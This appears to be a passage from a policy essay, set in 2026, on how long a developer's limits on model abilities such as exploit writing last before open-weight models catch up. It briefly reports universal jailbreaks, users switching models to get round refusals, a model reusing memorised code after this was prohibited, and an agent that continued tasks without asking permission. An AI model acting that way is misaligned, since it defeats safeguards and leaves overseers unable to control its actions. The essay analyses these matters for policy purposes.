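Pilz, Heim and Brown's paper explains why fixed limits wear out and moving ones can continue. It deals with the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. An investment of i dollars buys a certain number of calculations, which depends on the price and speed of the hardware. The developer's methods then turn those calculations into performance. The authors write this as

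p = f_a(f_h(i))

where p is performance, f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time. In one of their examples, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers who spend the most can reach levels nobody has reached. The terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which used them for improvements that let developers train models on less data.

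Suppose training efficiency improves fourfold in a year. A model that cost $1 billion to train then costs $250 million (the access effect), and a developer that still spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $4 billion the year before (the performance effect). Followers can therefore reach last year's abilities while the leader gains new ones to restrict.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a new ability reaching the largest investors first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals. By the time individuals can train a model with that ability, the largest investors have moved well beyond it. If the cost of matching a given model fell to a quarter each year, a company with $100 million could match the first $1 billion model after about 20 months. An individual with $10,000 would need more than eight years.

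Those waits are much longer than the ones in the binding-time table because this simple version of their model assumes that people can use only models they train themselves. With open weights, once one company has trained and published a model with X, the individual has to pay only to run it. A single release can therefore cut years from the last group's wait, and the remaining wait depends on the cost of running models rather than training them.

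The performance effect can also disappear. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget hardly helps any more and smaller developers have caught up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. If an ability has a ceiling, a moving limit on it would eventually leave developers with nothing new to withhold. It is not clear that hacking has a ceiling that matters in practice, since defenders keep changing their systems and attackers can take on harder targets.

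However, the leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else and now publish fewer of their methods. Both changes make their lead larger than efficiency alone would, so a moving limit has more to cover.

### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that the company expected such cyber abilities to spread and wanted to give defenders a head start.

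Kimi K3 finished the same range in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). If the restricted ability is finishing the range at least once, the lag was between three and four months, depending on which day in April the count starts. That is slightly less than the four to seven months used in the table.

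UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't block exploit work, so the limit ended 11 days earlier for people willing to use Moonshot's own service.

The lag is different if the ability is defined as finishing the range in most attempts. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source that could not open AISI's original page, Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in May. K3 finished only one in ten. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are stronger, but nobody seems to have published results for either on this range. If GLM-5.3 can finish most attempts, the lag was about three and a half months from the May result. If K3.1 Pro was the first that could, the lag was almost six months. If neither can, the lag was already more than six and a half months by early December.

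With only ten attempts per model, luck can affect the results a lot. If K3 and the April version of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, K3 would get one or none of their four combined successes about 29% of the time. The two could have been equally good, though K3 got only about halfway through the range on average. K3 and the May version are much less likely to be equally good, because if they were, a split as uneven as theirs would occur only about 3% of the time.

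Whether a model "ever finishes" a task also depends on how many times the tester runs it. A model that succeeds in 2% of runs has an 18% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs and an 87% chance in 100. More testing would make open-weight models appear to meet this standard sooner, and might do the same for closed models.

The right bar depends on the purpose of the limit. A developer worried about an attacker who needs to succeed only once should use "ever finishes". "Most attempts" suits a limit on agents that people would trust to work unsupervised. It may also suit a limit meant to prevent attacks on well-guarded networks, where each failure could alert the defenders.

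Other tests of the same kind of skill give different lags. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be luck. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, which would put the lag for exploit writing at Mythos Preview's level at four to five months. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 finished only three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was already at GLM-5.3's level, the lag on those tests was more than eight months.

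The formula also gives a testable forecast for the "ever finishes" bar. A state could have had K3 running within days of 27 July, or by late August at the latest. If smaller hardware adds six or seven months, a model that fits on a gaming card should first finish "The Last Ones" in January or February 2027. A later date would not be surprising, because such a card has so little memory.

### Coding without supervision

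Security may be unusual, so it helps to repeat the calculation for ordinary programming. Suppose a developer had barred its agents from working alone on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, because the agents had just become able to finish half of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level on 24 February 2025, according to METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks. Epoch AI dates the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, which had about the same horizon, to 6 November 2025, 8.4 months later.

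That is more than twice as long as the lag for finishing the cyber range once. Some of the difference may come from timing, since open-weight models improved quickly in 2026. The true lag may also have been shorter, because METR tests only some models and could have missed an earlier open-weight model that was good enough.

A company that used a host could have switched in December 2025 at the earliest, allowing a month for the work. For a home user with one graphics card, the estimate is May or June 2026, six or seven months after K2 Thinking's release. The limit would then have lasted about nine and a half months for the company and about 15 months for the home user.

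A stricter standard would again change the result. K2 Thinking's time horizon at an 80% success rate was only about 15 minutes, so it would not have ended a limit that barred hour-long tasks once the developer's agents could finish 80% of them. METR has published no time horizon for a later open-weight model that might have ended it.

### What would make the calculation fail

The calculation relies on past lags, so it can be wrong when capabilities jump suddenly, as they did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in roughly the usual time, but one case is weak evidence of how long catching up will take after the next jump.

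Open-weight models can also improve suddenly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about two months apart, and both use the same base model. In Z.ai's own tests, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3. In late July, a limit on exploit writing had perhaps a month left, though someone looking at K3's failure to build a single working exploit would probably have expected it to last well into the autumn.

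Pilz and colleagues give a reason to expect such surprises. A model gets better at predicting text smoothly with training, but a particular ability can appear abruptly. A lag calculated from an average score may therefore be accurate for general ability but wrong for the one ability a developer has restricted.

A release that never comes would cause the opposite error. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and Epoch lists it as available only through an API. It scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, while the best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Closed models had first passed 155 on 5 February. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, as it once did with Llama, the lag at that level would have been two months. Instead it was probably closer to six, since K3 seems to have been the first open-weight model to pass 155. Meta's decision not to publish the weights may have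 tripled the time a limit at that level could hold.

For this reason, it is better to give the chance that a limit has ended by a certain date than an average. Suppose three developers will match an ability after 6, 8 and 10 months, and each has an even chance of publishing the weights. The limit has a 50% chance of ending by month 6, 75% by month 8 and 87.5% by month 10. In the remaining 12.5% of cases, it continues until a fourth developer catches up or something else ends it. These figures overstate how long the limit will last if developers copy one another's decisions to publish, and understate it if they are all under pressure to stay closed.

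The calculation also fails if the test measures the wrong thing. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on open-source code with planted flaws. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it reconstructed from memory. Help Net Security reports that the model kept doing this in other tests even after the researchers prohibited it. Memory helps much less with a company's private software, so a limit on attacking such software could still hold after test scores suggest it has ended. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the error could affect both the closed and open models' scores used to measure the lag, and nobody has shown that it cancels out.

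## Whether one developer's limit is pointless

If a limit lasts only months, a developer may wonder whether it is worth setting. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2026 that some limits are not. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that there is "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models already handle. A broader version of his argument also covers tasks that open-weight models can't do yet:

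1. Open-weight models will soon match the ability that the developer restricts.
2. People can run those models as agents.
3. Nobody can stop them.
4. People whom a closed model refuses will switch to an open-weight one.
5. The limit therefore changes only who supplies the agent.

On long security tasks in 2026, open-weight models have been roughly four to seven months behind closed ones. They work as agents, though they finish fewer long tasks than closed models, and the best ones need a host or an expensive server. Once the weights are public, hosts and governments can make a model harder to use but can't recall it. The claims about switching and about what the limit changes are more doubtful.

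### What people do when a closed model refuses

The best-documented switch from closed to open-weight models was at Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems and moved through them over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to reconstruct what the agents had done by sending data from a log of more than 17,000 events to leading closed models through their APIs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

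This case shows that refused users do switch to open-weight models, at least if they have servers, skilled staff and an emergency. It is weak evidence about attackers, though, because Hugging Face was a defender. It also isn't an example of criminals turning to open weights, since the attack turned out to be OpenAI's breach, as The Next Web notes. Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, which would make their next switch quicker.

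Some security firms are already preparing for limits on closed models. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, explains why their company, Hacktron, tests open-weight models. Outright refusals bother them less than hidden safeguards that make a closed model worse at security work without their being able to tell why. They ran eight models in the same scaffold on a web application with 15 known flaws and weighted the scores toward the serious ones. GPT-5.5 scored 89%, DeepSeek V4 69%, GLM-5.2 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 46%.

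On that job, a firm that switched from Opus 4.8 to DeepSeek V4 would have done better, while one that switched from GPT-5.5 or the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 77%, would have done worse. But the test was small, with DeepSeek V4 finding eight of the flaws and Opus 4.8 finding six. Hacktron also sells the scaffold it used. It guesses that safeguards may have held Opus 4.8 back, but it isn't sure.

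### Tokens, requests and revenue

Most people who use open-weight models have probably never been refused anything. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 30% of those choosing open models gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy, according to Business Standard. Usage figures therefore show how willing people are to switch in general, but they are only indirect evidence of what people do after a refusal.

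On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models by token count in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of the tokens companies use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in early July 2026. Closed models lead by number of requests. Google handles 28.7% of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together handle about another 20%. The two measures differ because open-weight models do more of the long jobs, such as coding and agent work, where a single task can use many tokens. Tokens are the more relevant measure for limits on agents.

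Closed providers took 96% of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September 2025. Much of that share comes from higher prices rather than customer loyalty. Closed models handled about four-fifths of the activity in those months and cost nearly six times as much per request as open-weight models for output of similar quality, which works out to about 96% of the revenue.

The revenue figure is also about a year older than the token figures, and neither describes the whole market. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily because they don't have to change supplier. A company that wants only Claude would probably buy it directly from Anthropic and not appear in the data.

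Mozilla's broader survey of companies found that, among those with more than 1,000 employees that had begun using AI, closed models reached regular use 73% of the time and open ones 57%. At companies with two to 50 employees, the rates were 54% and 53%. Business Standard also presents the large-company figures as the shares of large enterprises using each kind of model, but its more detailed account treats them as success rates. On this measure, a small company loses almost nothing by switching from closed to open models, but a large one loses much of the benefit of the support it can afford to buy.

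Companies can also switch to an open-weight model for one task and keep using closed models for the rest. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says the decision to pay for closed models depends on the workload, not the organisation. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the programming start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6.

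This makes the high revenue share of closed models less reassuring for a developer that sets a limit. A customer could use Anthropic's models for almost all its work and send only the refused tasks to GLM. Anthropic would lose very little income, but its limit would have almost no effect on that customer.

Companies also have reasons besides refusals to keep a second model ready. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for about 20 days after a US export-control order. A company that set up an open-weight model after that could immediately use it for tasks its main model refused.

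### Who switches first

Nobody seems to have published a count of refused users who then used an open-weight model, so we have to infer the likely order from people's incentives.

Skilled attackers will probably be the first to switch to open-weight models. They need nobody's approval, and a model that refuses their requests is useless to them. Some may not need to switch at all, because they can get past a closed model's safeguards. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many kinds of forbidden request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers can fix those weaknesses, so attackers who rely on jailbreaks may have to keep finding new ones. Less skilled attackers will probably take longer to switch, since they may not know how to set up an open-weight agent.

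Security firms will probably switch to open-weight models soon after skilled attackers do. Much of their normal work looks like an attack, so closed models often refuse it, and the firms have the skills to run a replacement. Programmes for vetted customers, such as OpenAI's Daybreak, can keep some of them on closed models. Start-ups may also switch early, but mainly to save money. Kimi K3's output costs $15 per million tokens and GLM-5.2's costs $4.40, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Large companies will probably switch last, because closed models refuse few of their requests and they would have to repeat their legal and security checks.

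The order in which customers leave is unfortunate for a developer trying to stop attacks, because the attackers it worries about most leave early, along with many of the defenders it would like to help. Most of the customers who stay never wanted the blocked ability.

### Time for defenders

Even if every attacker eventually switches to open-weight models, a limit can reduce harm by delaying them. AISI calls this lag preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

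In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. She suggests using the time to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, to build defensive tools with the best models, and to plan for recovery after large attacks. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment against biological threats. People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the ability's spread or by foreseeing the ability earlier, for example by testing closed models.

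Toner opposes trying to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading. She argues that the cost of reproducing any given level of ability keeps falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people and would still fail. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where controls are at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner does support the present arrangement, in which the newest models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Her argument against permanent controls is therefore not a reason to drop a temporary limit.

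The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. As an invented example, suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. After a six-month delay, 25% would still be vulnerable when attackers gained the ability. If fixing half took two years, 84% would still be vulnerable. In both cases, the limit would also have prevented six months of attacks, which has some value even if defenders waste the time.

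The usual reply is that a few months is too short. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, agrees in Interconnects that the lag is a "natural buffer", but calls three, six and nine months all very short. He worries that heavy regulation of open weights would make people think they no longer had to prepare. Toner accepts that some buffers may be too short or some defences too hard to build. She adds that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare.

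Defenders can also make much better use of the delay if they have the restricted ability. Hugging Face had to change models during an investigation because the first model's safeguards treated the company as an attacker. A limit that exempts vetted defenders should therefore be considerably more useful than one that blocks everybody, provided the vetting is fast enough for a company under attack.

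### Whether the newest abilities are the most dangerous

A limit that always covers the latest models restricts abilities that people can't yet get elsewhere. If those abilities are the most dangerous, the limit could prevent a lot of harm even though each ability stays restricted for only a few months.

The security tests of July 2026 support this view. Kimi K3 failed to build a single working exploit on ExploitBench, where the strongest closed models often succeeded. According to TechInformed, the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 could sustain a long attack better than earlier open-weight models but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of tasks. If American developers had dropped their safeguards that month, attackers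 would have gained capabilities that no tested open-weight model offered. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 was producing working exploits, and the gap between open-weight and closed models was smaller.

Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI objects that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". SaferAI gave models offensive security and biology tasks that could serve harmful ends. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the security test on it. Someone planning an attack would get more use from an older model that helps than from a newer one that refuses.

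But that is partly because Anthropic's limit worked. If Opus 4.7 had complied as readily as GLM-5.2, the attacker could have used whichever model was stronger. Papadatos's results are a good reason to want safeguards on open-weight models too, but they don't justify removing them from closed models.

People also disagree about how dangerous the newest abilities are. Lambert thinks publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would have done relatively little harm in July 2026, though he admits there are few public tests to judge by. He expects much stronger models to follow, with greater risks, so he wants the best models to be available only in a controlled, closed form for several months before similar open-weight ones appear.

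### Customers who stay

Whether it matters that most customers stay depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, ten of whom plan an attack, and eight of those ten switch to another developer's model when the developer sets a limit. More than 99% of customers stay, but the limit stops only two of the ten attackers.

The argument that limits are pointless mostly doesn't apply to limits meant to prevent accidents, because it assumes that people want what the developer refuses. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model would carry on with a task without asking for permission. Few customers want an agent that ignores their instructions, so hardly anyone would look for an open-weight model with the same fault. If 90% of customers stay and accidents are spread evenly across all customers, the limit can prevent about 90% of the accidents it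 was designed for.

Such limits may matter especially for large companies. Mozilla's report finds no agreed standard for when an agent may take a serious, hard-to-reverse action, such as transferring money or changing an official record. Many companies presumably have no detailed rule of their own, so the closed developer's default settings apply. Someone who switches to an open-weight model has to choose those settings or accept the scaffold's defaults.

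### Whether open-weight developers copy the limit

A limit would last longer if open-weight developers adopted it too. Moonshot may have begun to do so when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed security material from the later training, although its own test suggests this had only a small effect.

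Moonshot may have been following the American developers, who had restricted this kind of ability since the spring. It may equally have been responding to the Chinese government, which the week before had proposed banning the export of some AI hacking technology. If it was responding to the government, the commitment would be more durable in China, but closed developers would deserve less credit for it.

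The commitment is also modest. It lets Moonshot release models with any hacking ability that closed models already have, so the permitted level rises whenever closed models improve. Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro by comparing it with closed models that had been public for at least three months. If it keeps to that comparison, a closed developer could delay Moonshot's releases by withholding a new model altogether, because only public models would count. Releasing the model with exploit writing blocked, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, would give Moonshot a public model for comparison.

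Other open-weight developers have shown fewer signs of adopting such a limit. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it later delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to strengthen the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release, often with little testing, and Moonshot's statement doesn't seem to have changed that yet.

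### When one permissive supplier is enough

All these replies face the same difficulty, which is that for some harms, one developer without a limit, open or closed, can supply everyone who wants help causing them. Suppose ten developers can build a model with a dangerous ability, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it restricted for a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 developers it is 12%. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it obstructs good uses along with bad ones, so society also needs to reduce the damage an ability can do once it has spread.

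One permissive supplier matters most if a single success can cause enormous harm and the people who want to cause that harm will search hard for a supplier. An engineered virus is the clearest example. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, is a mixed case because one supplier can serve every criminal, but the total damage depends on how many of them bother to switch to it and how skilled they are.

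| Harm | Is one permissive supplier enough? | What a single developer's limit can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Release of an engineered virus | Yes, if the model provides what the attackers lack | Delay it, while governments control materials and prepare |
| Attack by a well-resourced group on critical infrastructure | Mostly | Give the operators time to fix flaws |
| Ransomware and fraud | For skilled criminals | Keep the ability from those who don't switch |
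| Agents that exceed their instructions | No | Protect the customers who stay |

Experts disagree about how much models matter in the first case. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Building defences would take years even in the best case. A six-month delay would then do little to help build them, although it would still postpone the danger. @IT reports the opposing view that biological and nuclear weapons involve much greater practical obstacles than attacks on software. If so, laboratories and suppliers of materials can still stop people who have had help from a permissive model. Screening DNA orders is then especially valuable because it works whichever model the attacker used.

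Defenders may have more of an advantage in security. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, the fix works against every attacker. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because attackers change their methods faster than many organisations can respond. They may have different victims in mind, since a large website can fix its servers in a day, while a hospital with old equipment may stay exposed for years.

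Even where attackers need only one supplier, a developer's own limit can be useful. The first developer with a new ability may be the only possible supplier at first. If it releases the ability without a limit because others eventually will, attackers get it months earlier than they would have. The argument that a limit is pointless is much stronger for a developer whose rivals already sell or publish the same ability, which is the situation Sacks described.

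### Open-weight advocates and closed developers

In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), technology companies argue that open-weight models lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one provider. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and that outside researchers can find and fix an open model's weaknesses. Many signatories gain commercially from open weights, including Nvidia, which sells the chips, and companies that host the models, such as Together AI.

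The letter concerns government restrictions and includes no request for closed developers to drop their own limits. A company can sign it without contradicting its own refusal to let customers use its agents for hacking. OpenAI and Google both signed it while keeping their strongest models closed.

OpenAI's position was less clear in the days before it signed. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a concern about open weights. Critics, including Sacks, warned that rules made in the name of safety could protect the largest companies from competition. The next day, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese ones.

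Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign the letter. Amodei nonetheless denies that he ever asked for a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He instead wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. This would deal with the permissive supplier directly, but only if it applied worldwide, and Amodei accepts that China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible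 because it is in China's interest too.

### Governments and calls to slow down

The US government has not settled on a position. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Interconnects, citing Axios, reports that officials had earlier considered making companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing security risks covers certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones, whose developers, unlike those of closed models, can't block a dangerous use after release. Lambert argues that a ban would make matters worse in the short term, because American defenders would have only models that refuse some security work while attackers abroad used Chinese ones.

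Other governments have different priorities. The UK's AISI sees benefits as well as risks in open weights, and uses its findings to urge organisations to strengthen their defences. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has warned against depending on others for technology that hospitals and power grids need, which is a reason to want models Europe can run itself. China's top leaders support open weights. The country's AI rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, though the draft export controls would add restrictions on hacking technology.

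On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request, quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), is for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request doesn't mention open weights.

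An agreement between governments to slow AI development could affect open-weight developers, depending on how it defines the frontier. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems from those aimed at a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced systems takes huge data centres, so governments could slow the few companies that have them without restricting models that people already run at home. Moonshot and Z.ai might come under such an agreement if their training runs were large enough and China joined, whether or not they published the weights. If only the closed American developers slowed down, open-weight developers could keep catching up, and limits on the American models would not hold as long.
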